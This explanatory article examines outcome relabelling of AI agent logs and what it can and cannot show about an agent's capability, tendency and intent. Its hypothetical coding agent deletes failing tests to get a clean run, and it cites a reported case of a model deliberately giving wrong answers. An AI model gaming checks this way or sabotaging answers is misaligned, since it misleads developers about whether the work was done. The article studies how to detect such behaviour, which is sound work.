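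An agent that was supposed to cool a cup may have wandered through several rooms before it put a mug in the fridge. Training it to copy the whole episode would also teach it to wander. The large model therefore marks each action as relevant or irrelevant to the new goal. The agent still sees the irrelevant actions during training but doesn't learn to reproduce them. Easy goals turn up most often, so the method also gives each example a weight:

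weight = (relevant actions / all actions)^0.8 × relevant actions

An episode with four relevant actions out of 30 gets a weight of about 0.8. If it had contained only those four actions, its weight would be 4. The method thus gives more weight to efficient episodes and to goals that take more steps.

In ALFWorld rooms not seen in training, the agent's average success over three training runs rose from 75.9% to 96.3%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop where each episode can achieve only one goal, the average score rose from 62.6 to 66.5. Masking helps weak agents most. With only 800 human-provided examples, success in unfamiliar rooms was 83.6% with masking and 58.2% without it. Using the full list of goals also helps. When Li and colleagues relabelled only failed episodes by their final goal, as earlier methods did, an agent trained on all the available examples reached 70.2%, compared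 with 78.4% without relabelling.

The large model was much better at describing these episodes than at doing the chores. When it acted as the agent, it completed 20.9% of the tasks in unfamiliar rooms. This makes sense because a labeller can read what each action did in a finished episode, while an agent has to predict it.

The method needs a list of possible goals, which household simulations have and open-ended work lacks. Li and colleagues also warn that an unintended goal may be worthless to the user or even harmful. For example, relabelling would turn the invented agent's 60 deleted tests into 60 successful examples of deleting a failing test. Li and colleagues suggest scoring each new goal for usefulness and filtering out harmful ones.

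### Changing the steps, repeating the task and scoring actions

Hu, Van Durme and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting*, let the model rewrite the agent's steps as well. In one episode, an agent fails to pick up a grey key but sees a grey star on the way. Their method, ECHO, writes short instructions for fetching the star and keeps them in the agent's memory for later tasks. With GPT-4o in a simulated set of rooms, an agent using ECHO earned 80% more reward on average than a basic agent. In a second simulation, where the agent had to question colleagues to find information, a simpler method of written self-criticism gave more accurate answers than ECHO. The instructions may help the agent, but they describe steps it never took, so an analyst can't count fetching the star as an achieved outcome.

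Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, also write a new task for a failed episode, but then ask the agent to do it. Roughly half of the failed episodes become successes this way. In the other half, the new task may have described the episode poorly, or the agent may have been unable to repeat what it did. BREW turns the results into written advice that the agent can look up. With one pair of models, this raised success on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, from 53.3% to 61.7%. That gain comes from the whole system, of which relabelling is a small part.

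A method from October 2026 leaves the goal alone and uses the outcome to decide which actions deserve credit. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, have the model calculate how likely it finds an action it took, first from what it knew at the time and then with the final observation added. The weight of the action is:

weight = (likelihood with the outcome / likelihood without it) / the episode's average ratio

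Suppose an action's likelihood rises from 0.4 to 0.6, a ratio of 1.5, and the average ratio in the episode is 1.2. The action's weight is then 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25, so it receives 25% more credit for the episode's reward. Each likelihood is an adjusted average over the action's words, and the method limits extreme weights.

With this method, Qwen2.5-1.5B completed 96.35% of ALFWorld tasks and 79.43% of WebShop tasks. These rates are 5.47 and 5.60 percentage points higher than with GiGPO, a similar method that doesn't use the outcome in this way. But the weights multiply the original reward, so an episode with no reward still has none. If only a repaired test earned a reward, none of the 90 logging functions would earn any. Chakrabarti and Indurthi also say that their scores represent "retrospective relevance rather than causal contribution". Given that an episode ended with a logging function,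 a model will assign a higher probability to the action that created the function, whatever the agent's reason for it.

### Whether the new labels are true

Ding did the most thorough check. Three doctoral students read episodes alongside their new requests, without seeing the original ones, and judged by majority vote whether each episode correctly and completely fulfilled its new request. Of the 137 WebArena requests that passed both models, 133 (97.1%) were valid, with a 95% interval from about 93% to 99%. For ToolBench, 96.0% of 132 were valid.

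Those percentages measure precision, which is the main concern for training because discarding an example does little harm. An analyst who wants to count outcomes also needs to know how many valid labels the check rejects, which can be roughly estimated from the WebArena sample. GPT-4o-mini alone accepted 169 of 200 requests, of which 159 were valid. Another 12 of the 31 rejected requests were valid, making 171 in total. If the 133 valid requests that passed both models come from the same sample, the stricter check accepts 78% of valid requests. It would also miss any outcomes that the first model never proposed.

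Li and colleagues checked 200 relabelled ALFWorld examples themselves and found 180 correct (90%). One incorrect label was "put a cool tomato in fridge", when the agent had used the fridge to cool the tomato but hadn't left it there. Li and colleagues don't report how many achieved goals the large model overlooked. In their third benchmark, a crafting game, the item the agent made appears in the on-screen text, so they read it directly and needed no judge for that part. Analysts who can read the outcome directly remove most of the doubt about the label.

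ECHO's instructions need a different test, because there is no episode to compare them with. Hu and colleagues gave 40 of these instructions to an agent, which reached the goal in 34 cases (85%). In four of the six failures the agent departed from the instructions, and in the other two the instructions contained an impossible step.

A high score on such checks depends on what counts as fulfilling a request, as one of Ding's worked examples shows. A user of the code-hosting site GitLab asked for their open issues that nobody had updated in the last 30 days, with labels. The agent found 11 open issues and filtered for those updated in the last 30 days, which left eight. It reported: "8 open issues, all recent, no stale issues found." AgentHER's new request was for a list of all the user's open issues, with labels and dates. Both models accepted it, with confidences of 0.86 and 0.91, because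 the 11 issues and their details appeared in the tool results.

But the agent never gave the user that list. Its closing message contained a wrong total and named no issues, so a user who had made the new request would have been dissatisfied. The label is true only if success means that the information appeared on the agent's screen, not that the user received it. AgentHER also seems to have misdiagnosed the original failure. It concluded that no issue met the user's condition, but eight of the 11 open issues were recent, which leaves three that apparently did.

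### Useful labels and accurate labels

Ding's tests with Qwen2.5-7B on WebArena show why better performance after training is not reliable evidence that the labels are accurate.

| Training data | False labels among those accepted | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Successful episodes only | – | 17.8% |
| With relabelled failures that passed the full procedure | 2.9% | 26.5% |
| With relabelled failures, no confidence threshold | 15.0% | 22.3% |
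| With failures paired with random requests | Not measured | 20.4% |

Accurate labels do help, since the cleanest ones gave the best result. But training on failures with randomly chosen requests also beat training on successes alone, although most of those requests almost certainly didn't match their episodes. The model probably learned something about operating websites from the actions themselves, regardless of the request. Performance can also depend on how the labels are used. Ding normally adds a training stage that teaches the model to prefer the new request to the old one for the same episode. Without that stage, the same labels led to 24.0% instead of 26.5%.

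A false label may therefore do little harm in training, where it is one example among thousands and the actions may still be instructive. But in a count of outcomes, it adds an event that didn't happen. If an analyst relabelled the 90 logging episodes and 10% of the new labels were false, as in the ALFWorld sample, nine of the reported logging functions would not exist. Labels used for measurement need to be checked by hand, as with any other judge.

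### One logging episode, relabelled by hand

In one of the 90 invented episodes, a developer asks the agent to fix a function that calculates shipping costs. The agent makes 30 tool calls, and the developer sends no further messages. The log contains the following evidence.

| Part of the log | Content |
|---|---|
| Old request | Fix the fault in the shipping-cost function so that its test passes |
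| Call 8 | The agent writes a function that adds a line to a file called debug.log |
| Call 9 | It makes the shipping-cost function call the new one |
| Call 10 | It runs the test, which fails |
| Call 11 | It opens debug.log, which lists the time, weight and price for four parcels |
| Call 30 | It compares the project with the original and finds no other changes |
| Closing message | It reports that the fault remains and that the program now logs each calculation |
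| New request | Record the time, weight and price in a file whenever the program calculates a shipping cost |

The log supports each part of the new request. Call 9 links the logging to the shipping calculation, call 11 confirms what the file contains, and call 30 shows that the agent didn't remove the function later. The agent also tells the developer about the function in its closing message, whereas the agent in the GitLab example didn't report its list. The episode counts as a failure under the old request and a success under the new one. Only calls 8 to 11 are relevant for training, so the method of Li and colleagues would mask the other 26.

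Other requests would go beyond what the episode shows. "Add logging throughout the project" would be a false label, because the agent changed only one existing function. "Add logging to help find the fault" includes a purpose, which the final state of the files can't confirm. If call 11 were missing, the log would not show whether the function works, so an analyst would have to run the code before relabelling the episode.

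## Whether relabelled outcomes measure capability or tendency

After relabelling, the 90 invented logging episodes have a 100% success rate at "add a logging function". Any other agent would also score 100%, however poor it was, because only episodes that contain the function receive the new label. An analyst can learn more by including all 1,000 episodes in the count, but still can't tell how often the agent would write the function if a developer asked for it.

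### A success rate that cannot fall

An agent can "pretend post hoc" that the states it reached during an episode were its goals (Zhang and Stadie, 2022, *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*). *GCHR* (2025), a paper on training with relabelled goals, notes that the relabelled examples have positive rewards "by construction". This is useful for training, but it makes the success rate on relabelled goals uninformative as a measurement, because an agent that typed random commands would also score 100% at producing whatever files it left behind.

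Relabelling also discards what the episode showed about the original goal. *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that sets out for point B and ends up at point C. The usual method treats the journey as a good demonstration of how to reach C and ignores that the same actions failed to reach B. The paper's method scores each journey against both goals. An analyst can do the same with logs, counting a logging episode as both a success at logging and a failed repair.

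### Two conditional rates

Capability and tendency can both be written as the probability of an outcome g. They differ in what the user requested:

capability = P(g occurs | the user requests g)

tendency = P(g occurs | the user requests something else)

The vertical bar means "given that". *USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) draws the same distinction in robot training, between the goal the robot receives and the goal used to score it. For capability, the two goals are the same, but in a relabelled episode the agent worked on one goal and the analyst scores the episode on another.

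With every episode in the denominator, relabelling gives 90 of 1,000, or 9%, with a 95% interval from 7.4% to 10.9%. This estimates a tendency, namely how often the agent writes a logging function when a developer asks for a test repair, given that mix of tests. Nobody requested a logging function in any of the 1,000 episodes, so they contain no observations of the agent's capability to write one when asked. It might succeed in 99% of such cases, or in 5%. Another million test repairs would narrow the interval around 9% but would not help determine the success rate on request.

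Even a measure of tendency needs a carefully chosen denominator. Methods such as Ding's relabel only failed episodes, so they would miss any outcome that an agent achieved alongside a successful repair. They would miss none of the 90 logging functions here, because all of them come from episodes in which the test still failed.

### The ten-door case

A hypothetical agent faces ten doors. Each request names one door, but the agent ignores it and opens a door at random. It scores 10% against the original requests, but 100% if an analyst relabels every episode with the door that opened.

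Two other agents help show what each measure detects. One always opens door 7, and the other opens whichever door the request names.

| Measure | Opens a random door | Always opens door 7 | Opens the requested door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success after relabelling | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Opens door 7 when asked for door 7 | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Opens door 7 when asked for another door | 10% | 100% | 0% |
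| Difference that asking makes, in percentage points | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Opens the requested door, averaged over all ten | 10% | 10% | 100% |

Relabelling can't tell the three agents apart. Measuring how often an agent opens door 7 when asked identifies the random agent, but the agent that would have opened door 7 anyway still gets a perfect score. Subtracting how often each agent opens door 7 without being asked solves this. If the difference is large, the agent can direct its actions towards the outcome.

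A real robot arm has behaved much like the agent that always opens door 7. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained an arm controlled by a model that takes camera images and written instructions. They wanted it to put a green container in a bowl, but at first it often grasped a roll of tape regardless of the instruction. Relabelled as "pick up the tape", those attempts are successes, and they show that the arm can pick up tape, although asking for the tape would have made little difference to how often it did so.

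In simulation, Xu and colleagues also told a robot to close a microwave, but it repeatedly went for a mug instead. After training that included relabelled failures, it went for the mug in 0% of attempts under that instruction, and its success at closing the microwave rose from 0% to 94%. This shows that an unrequested behaviour disappeared. Showing that the instruction now controls what the robot does would also require asking it for the mug.

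The difference can also miss a capability when the agent already produces the outcome unasked. A coding agent might run the tests after an edit in 95% of episodes without being told to and in 99% when told, a difference of only four points, although it is plainly able to run tests. An analyst should therefore report both rates as well as the difference. Where an outcome is already habitual, it helps to request an alternative, such as running only one of the tests, just as asking for door 3 exposes the agent that always opens door 7.

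### Reweighting the old episodes

It may seem possible to calculate the capability from episodes with other requests. The agent's choices depend on the request, but an analyst with access to the model can work out how likely it would have been to take the same actions under the new one. Each episode then gets a weight:

weight = product over all steps of P(action | g requested) / P(action | original request)

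The capability estimate is the sum of the weights of the episodes that reached g, divided by the total number of episodes. For the agent that opens doors at random, every weight is 1 and the estimate for door 7 is 10%, which is correct. The calculation fails for the agent that opens the requested door. This agent never opens door 7 when the request names another door, so there is nothing to reweight and the estimate is 0% instead of 100%. The method works only if the agent sometimes reaches g when nobody has asked for g.

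Long episodes cause a further problem because the ratios for each step are multiplied together. In Xu and colleagues' data from robot attempts, the typical ratio for a single step was 0.94, so a typical action was nearly as likely under the new instruction as under the old one. Multiplying that ratio over 40 steps gives a weight of about 0.08, and over 400 steps about 20 trillionths. The median product in their data was about two trillionths, and 16.6% of the products were too small for the computer to distinguish from zero. The largest tenth carried 68.7% of the total weight, so an estimate built on these weights depends on a handful of episodes.

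For training, Xu and colleagues used only the ratio at each single step and accepted a small bias, but that shortcut doesn't yield a success rate. A coding agent's user also replies differently to different requests, and weighting the agent's own actions can't correct for that.

### When the result is partly luck

Some tests pass or fail at random because they depend on timing. Suppose one passes 20% of the time regardless of the code. An agent reruns it without changing anything, and it passes. If the analyst relabels the episode with the goal "get the test to pass", it becomes an example of rerunning as a successful method. Episodes where the rerun failed get other labels, so every relabelled example of this goal shows the method working.

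Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate the problem with a game that offers three choices. The safe choice always pays 1. One of the two gambles pays 1 half the time, but it loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. The data contain all three choices equally often. Among the episodes that earned exactly 1, two thirds used the safe choice and one third used this gamble. A program that copies those episodes earns on average:

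2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17

More data would not improve this, because the selection excludes the lost gambles. Paster and colleagues prove more generally that a program imitating the episodes with a given result can reach that result every time only if knowing the result reveals nothing about how the environment's chance events turned out. Earning 1 fails this condition, because it reveals that any gamble in the episode was won.

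Their remedy groups episodes by something that doesn't depend on luck, such as the choice made, and uses each group's average outcome. In tests where the best possible score was 1, it raised the score from −0.02 to 1.0 in the gambling game and from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against a partly random opponent.

Schramm and colleagues call the same flaw in relabelling a "survivorship bias" and derive its exact size. In simplified form:

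P(s′ | s, a, g) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(g | s′) / P(g | s, a)

Here the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. P(g | …) is the probability that the episode later receives the label g, given what has happened so far. The full version also accounts for the original goal and the number of steps left. The left side is how often s′ follows the action in examples labelled g, and the first term on the right is how often it really follows. The fraction is the bias, which exceeds 1 when a lucky arrival in s′ makes g more likely.

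The actual chance that a rerun test passes is 20%. If each episode is labelled with its final result, the probability of the label "test passes" is 1 after a pass and 0.2 after a rerun. The bias is the ratio of these probabilities, 1 / 0.2 = 5, so the apparent chance of a pass is 0.2 × 5, or 100%.

Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, analyse a case similar to the ten-door one. They add an action to an environment that moves the agent to a random place and freezes it there. In the ten-door corridor, this would be a button that opens a random door. They prove that hindsight replay, the standard form of relabelling in robot training, overestimates the value of this action for every goal. In their experiments, the program learned to choose it every time.

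The standard method often keeps the original goal in one example out of five and relabels the other four. If requests are spread evenly over the doors, 80% of the button presses labelled "door 7" are relabelled successes, and the remaining 20% succeed one time in ten. The button therefore appears to open door 7 in 82% of presses (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.10), when it really does so in 10%.

This bias can change what an agent learns to do. In simulations by Schramm and colleagues, a car trained with ordinary relabelling learned to run a red light, while one trained with their corrected version learned to wait. When a simulated robot threw a ball with a 50% chance of wind, it hit its target 75% of the time with the correction and 55% without it.

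The bias disappears if an action in a given state always has the same result. Blier and Ollivier prove this for environments where every target can be reached from every starting point. *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Chen, 2023) studies only environments without chance events, to avoid the bias. Many of a coding agent's commands always have the same result on a fixed copy of a project, but interactions with websites, network services and other people do not.

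Relabelling doesn't measure capability, even when the environment involves no luck. If turning handle 7 always opens door 7, a training algorithm can correctly learn this from the relabelled episodes. But the random agent turns handle 7 in only 10% of the episodes where somebody asks for door 7. The proof concerns what an algorithm can learn about actions from the data, whereas capability depends on which actions the agent already chooses when asked.

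Wu and Chen also point out that an agent may reach a goal by accident and be unable to stay there, as when a puck slides across the target. They count a success only if the goal still holds when the episode ends. For a coding agent, that rule would exclude a test that passed halfway through the episode and failed again after the next edit.

### Many descriptions fit the same episode

So far, g has been a fixed outcome. In practice, a person or a model decides what to call the outcome after seeing it, which makes it easy to label almost any episode a success.

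Suppose the labeller has a list of 1,000 possible outcomes, and each arises by chance in 0.2% of episodes. If they arise independently, the probability that an episode contains at least one is:

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.86

The labeller could credit about 86% of episodes with an achievement even if the agent acted at random. Overlap between real outcomes lowers this figure, since a new function often comes with a new file. But a model that writes its own descriptions can choose from far more than 1,000, which raises it.

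The problem remains when an analyst counts outcomes over many episodes. By chance, each outcome on the list would appear in about two of 1,000 episodes. Finding an outcome chosen beforehand in eight episodes would be impressive, because chance alone produces eight or more only about once in 900 tries. But if the analyst searches 1,000 outcomes, the probability that at least one appears that often by chance is roughly two in three. To keep the risk of a false discovery below 5% for the whole list, the analyst would have to require at least ten appearances.

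The level of detail in the new goal also matters. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) compares two ways of relabelling a robot's episodes. If the new goal is the complete final state, the robot has to reproduce irrelevant details such as the position of its gripper. Average success on manipulation tasks rose from 24.5% to 55.0% when the new goal included only the relevant parts, such as where a cube ended up.

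Describing a logged outcome in too much detail can also mislead. "The agent wrote a file with these four lines and these exact times" is true of one episode and will probably never be true of another. That outcome would have seemed very improbable in advance, but so would the exact end state of any episode, even one in which the agent typed at random. A low probability is therefore informative only if somebody might have requested the outcome, as described, without seeing the episode.

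At the other extreme, some descriptions were true before the agent did anything. When a robot's task is to push a block, relabelling rewards every episode in which the robot never touches the block, because the block is already at its new "goal". *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Chuck, Feng et al., 2025) filters out such episodes using a model trained to predict the block's motion with and without the robot. It keeps only the episodes where the two predictions differ. With this filter, learning needed as little as a quarter of the data.

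The simpler check, whether the object moved, isn't always enough. In the air hockey experiments, the puck often moves without the robot's help. A software project can likewise change during an episode because a colleague saves a file or an automatic update runs.

### Errors by the labelling model

A model that writes the labels adds its own errors. Xu and colleagues warn that a model asked to describe a robot's attempt "will usually produce some instruction", even if the robot only moved by accident. They therefore gave the model a list of the objects in the scene and let it answer "Nothing". In a separate query, they asked whether the attempt fulfilled the new instruction and allowed "unsure" as an answer. The robot learned less efficiently when they removed the list or either of these answers.

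Ding's results indicate that a second check lets fewer invalid requests through. When one model wrote and approved the new requests, human raters found 5.9% of them invalid. The figure was 4.4% when the same model checked the requests twice at different settings, and 2.9% with two different models, which are less likely to share a mistake if they were trained separately.

As with any judge, errors of this size matter little when an outcome is common, but when it is rare, false positives can outnumber the real cases.

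Repeated attempts make errors more likely. Ding's procedure allows three tries. If each had an independent 5% chance of getting a false description accepted, at least one would succeed 14% of the time.

### What relabelling can reveal

Relabelling is still useful for studying capability, because a relabelled log can reveal skills that nobody thought to test. When Ding sorted the requests from one set of web tasks into 18 types, the agent's successful episodes covered 11 of them. The relabelled failures covered those 11 and three more, including comparing prices within a range and searching across several sites.

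An outcome that chance almost never produces is also evidence of ability. Random edits to a project don't yield a working function that records the time, weight and price of every shipment, so one episode in which the agent worked out such a function by itself is enough to show the ability. This conclusion depends on how hard the outcome is to reach by accident, so the 90 of 90 doesn't strengthen it.

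We can reasonably expect a model trained to follow instructions to usually write the function when asked, too. But this isn't certain, because the robot with the tape had the skill and still ignored the instruction. The agent also chose where to add logging, and may have picked only easy places. A developer might ask for logging in a complicated part of the program, which would be harder.

### Safeguards

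The most direct check is to ask the agent for the relabelled outcome in fresh runs. When Kirtania and colleagues had their agent attempt the new tasks written for its failed episodes, only about half of the attempts succeeded, compared with the 100% success rate that relabelling alone would have given. The experiment was small, with 20 to 30 training tasks per benchmark and about ten repeated attempts on the benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. Five successes in ten attempts would be compatible with a true success rate from 24% to 76%.

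To test the invented agent, an analyst could restore 200 of the projects to their original state and divide them at random into two groups. In one group the agent gets the old request to repair the test, and in the other a request to add a logging function, with the same tools and time limit. Two possible results are:

| Result | Function appears when requested | Function appears with the old request | Difference in points (95% interval) |
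|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can write it on request | 92 of 100 | 9 of 100 | 83 (75 to 91) |
| The request has little effect | 12 of 100 | 9 of 100 | 3 (−5 to 11) |

The original 1,000 episodes fit both results equally well. Random assignment matters because developers who want logging may have different projects from those who want a test repaired.

Fresh runs cost money, so an analyst will want to choose carefully which outcomes to test. Listing the outcomes before reading the logs avoids a search through thousands of descriptions. An analyst who doesn't know what to list can look for interesting outcomes in 500 of the episodes, settle on their definitions, and then count them in the other 500.

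Every episode in that second half belongs in the denominator, including those where the labeller found nothing or was unsure. In Ding's web tasks, a rate based only on relabelled failures would leave out the 856 failures that the procedure did not relabel.

The count then needs a chance baseline. One that takes little work is to check the description written for one episode against other episodes chosen at random. If "the project has one more file" fits 40% of them, we learn little about the agent from its achieving that outcome. For changes that might happen without the agent, the analyst can run a copy of the project for the same length of time with no agent at work and see whether they still occur. This is a practical version of the question Chuck and colleagues ask about the block.

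Asking an agent to produce the outcome can understate its capability if the agent objects to the request. The hypothetical agent deleted 60 tests without being asked. If told to delete a failing test, it might refuse or ask for a reason, so its success rate could be lower than 6%. The analyst would have to count refusals separately from failed attempts.

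## Why an achieved outcome does not establish an intended one

Fresh runs can show whether the invented coding agent can write a logging function on request, but not why it wrote 90 such functions, or deleted 60 tests, when developers had asked for something else. Outcome relabelling assigns the goal "delete the test" to the 60 deletions. That label describes the result accurately, but an agent can cause a result without having aimed for it.

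### What it means to intend an outcome

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a definition that applies to programs as well as people. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been certain to produce the same outcome:

value of the chosen action ≤ value of the alternative, with the outcome guaranteed

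In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would no longer want the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway. The loss of the car is a side effect, since he would still want the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed without it.

Suppose a clean test run is worth 10 to an agent, and deleting a file subtracts 1 because the developer may complain. Deleting the failing test is then worth 9, and leaving it alone is worth 0. If the run were certain to be clean anyway, leaving the test alone would be worth 10 and the agent would not delete it, so the agent intends the clean run. The deletion also makes the tests finish two seconds sooner. If they were certain to finish sooner anyway, leaving the test alone would still be worth 0 and the agent would still delete it,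 so the extra speed is a side effect.

Some actions have several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Someone may give to charity to help people, to impress friends and to pay less tax. The full definition therefore uses the smallest set of outcomes that would together make the alternative as good as the action taken.

Necessary steps towards a goal also count as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, since it would skip that step if the beans were already there. Similarly, an agent that deletes a test to get a clean run intends both the deletion and the clean run. Relabelling the episode as "delete the test" may therefore describe an intended action but leave out its purpose.

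Intent also depends on what the agent believes. In a standard philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian.

Intent also does not depend on success. Ward and colleagues describe a robot surgeon that operates on a patient who would certainly die without surgery, and the patient dies anyway. The surgeon intended to save the patient, but outcome relabelling would record the operation as a successful example of killing a patient.

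### One missing test, five explanations

In another invented episode, the file with the failing test is missing at the end and the remaining tests pass. The log shows that the agent removed the folder containing the file, which is consistent with at least five explanations.

| Explanation | What the agent was doing | Would it still have removed the folder if the test were about to disappear anyway? |
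|---|---|---|
| Intended workaround | Removing the failing test to get a clean run | No |
| Side effect | Clearing the folder for a new set of tests, knowing this one would go too | Yes |
| Accident | Deleting temporary files, but with the wrong folder name in the command | Yes |
| Mistake | Deleting what it took to be its own spare copy of the tests | Yes |
| Misread instruction | Obeying "get rid of the failing test", by which the developer meant a repair | No |

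The agent meant to remove the developer's test in two of the five cases, but it was evading the check in only one of them. Sorting the cases by whether the deletion was deliberate would therefore group an obedient agent with one that cheats.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a real case in which a model probably misread an instruction. The prompt told Gemma 3 27B to answer a question about viruses with a single letter, and said that a correct answer would help the user build a biological weapon. Gemma often chose a wrong letter and then announced that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to announce this. Smith and colleagues think Gemma may have taken the demand for a single letter as an instruction about how to refuse.

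An unintended deletion can still be the agent's fault. Some legal definitions of intent include "indirect intent", which covers the nearly certain side effects of an intended act. A person who bombs a plane for the insurance money is guilty of murdering the passengers, even if their deaths were not part of the aim. Ward and colleagues leave indirect intent out of their definition because they want to identify the reasons for an action. A developer whose test was deleted may care more about whether the agent could have foreseen the loss than about its reasons.

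### Relabelling as a guess about the agent's goal

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from what an agent did to the goal it was pursuing. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, showed that relabelling is a special case of it. Their general formula for the probability of a goal, given an episode, is:

P(goal | episode) ∝ P(goal) × exp(return − log Z)

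The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(goal) is the prior probability of the goal, before anyone looks at the episode. The return is the total reward the episode would have earned under that goal. The normaliser Z sums exp(return) over every episode that could have happened, weighted by how readily the environment allows each one. The formula follows from Bayes' rule and the assumption that the agent makes mistakes at random and makes those that lose more reward less often.

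The normaliser corrects for how easy a goal is to meet. Suppose ten episodes are possible and equally easy to bring about. Nine of them change a file, and one of those nine also repairs the fault. Meeting a goal earns a reward of 2. An agent that only wanted to change a file would produce the repair in 11% of its attempts, while one that wanted the repair would do so in 45%. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, a repair makes it 80% likely that the agent wanted the repair. Without the normaliser, the two goals would tie, because the repair episode earns 2 under either, and if the easy goal carried a larger reward, every episode would be assigned to it. Eysenbach and colleagues illustrate this failure with two tasks.

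Ordinary relabelling by the final state follows from the formula only if the agent's reward is 0 for ending in the goal state and minus infinity for ending anywhere else. Since exp(−∞) is 0, every goal the agent missed has a probability of zero, and the state it reached has a probability of 100%. The prior no longer matters, provided it isn't zero. Relabelling therefore treats every outcome as intended, as if the agent never failed. Eysenbach and colleagues remark that this reward is "rarely the metric of success that we actually care about".

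The result is very different with a finite penalty. Suppose the agent can reach ten states equally easily, including a repaired fault and a new logging function. Before reading the log, an analyst thinks there is a 95% chance that the agent was aiming for the repair and a 5% chance that it was aiming for the logging function. The episode ends with the logging function in place.

| Penalty for missing the goal | How often the agent would reach its goal | Probability that it was aiming for the logging function |
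|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 28% |
| 3 | 69% | 51% |
| 5 | 94% | 89% |
| Infinite | 100% | 100% |

The invented agent repairs the fault 70% of the time, which is close to the row with a penalty of 3. Even in that row, a prior of 5% is generous because the developer had asked for a repair. With a prior of 1%, the probability that the agent was aiming for the logging function falls to 17%.

This objection does not apply to relabelling as a training method. Eysenbach and colleagues describe relabelling as finding the task for which an episode would have been optimal, assuming it was optimal for some task. They prove that the resulting labels fit an ideal agent's behaviour at least as well as the original ones. In training, the engineers already know which goal they gave the robot. The assumption becomes a problem when an analyst treats what follows from it as a finding about the agent.

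### What 60 deletions reveal

With realistic assumptions, Bayes' rule can give a more useful answer for the deleted tests. We consider only the 300 invented episodes where the agent failed to repair the fault, and suppose each has one of three explanations. The agent may be gaming the check, looking for any way to make the run pass. It may think the test is obsolete, or it may be following a project note that tells contributors to remove certain tests.

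Each of these explanations can also lead to something other than a deletion. An agent that games the check may mark the test as skipped instead, and one that considers the test obsolete may just tell the developer. To get the probability of each explanation after a deletion, we multiply its prior probability by the chance that it leads to a deletion, then divide by the sum of these products across all the explanations.

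| Explanation | Prior | Chance of deletion | Prior × chance | Probability after a deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming the check | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 29% |
| Thinking the test obsolete | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 35% |
| Following a project note | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 35% |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.17 | 100% (before rounding) |

Seeing a deletion raises the probability of gaming from 10% to 29%, but gaming is still less likely than either alternative. Of the 60 deletions, we would expect about 18 to be gaming. If we relabelled the episodes, we would conclude that the agent wanted the test gone in all 60. That is right in a narrow sense, since all three explanations involve a deliberate deletion, but it doesn't distinguish the 18 or so cases that should worry the developer from the rest.

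The 29% depends on the assumed priors and deletion chances, most of which can't be checked against the count of deletions. Together they predict about 51 deletions in 300 episodes, reasonably close to the actual 60. A second analyst could use priors of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, with deletion chances of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.05. These also predict 51 deletions, but now gaming accounts for 88% of them, so the deletion rate alone isn't enough to tell which analyst is right.

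Other evidence in the log can help if it is more likely under one explanation than another. If a project has no note about removing tests, that explanation is ruled out and the probability of gaming rises to 45%. Suppose also that agents that game the check leave the deletion out of their closing message 90% of the time, and other agents leave it out 15% of the time. Under the original priors, an unmentioned deletion then has a 71% probability of being gaming. Estimating those two rates would require episodes where the reason for the deletion is already known, and those are hard to find.

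The list of explanations may also be incomplete. Smith and colleagues suggest that when models modify tests to get a pass, the behaviour is usually a reflex from training, not a strategy. A model that earned rewards for passing tests might have learned to remove failing ones. Such a deletion may have no purpose, and the calculation above has no row for that possibility.

### Why more behaviour may not settle the question

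The disagreement between the two analysts is a mild case of a general problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split the explanation of any behaviour into a goal and a "planner", the procedure that turns the goal into actions, including its biases and errors. An observer sees only the actions. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the goal and produce that behaviour regardless.

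The invented agent repaired 700 of 1,000 faults. An agent that wants to repair faults and is fairly good at it would produce these episodes, but so would an agent that wants the faults to stay and has a planner that reliably picks the wrong action for its goal. The first explanation is more natural, but further logs can't separate the two, because the ambiguity remains even when the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

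The paper argues that preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help either. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost no complexity. Some of the simplest explanations are also empty, such as one in which the agent's only goal is to do whatever it does. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the proof, because it relies on a "reasonable" way of measuring simplicity.

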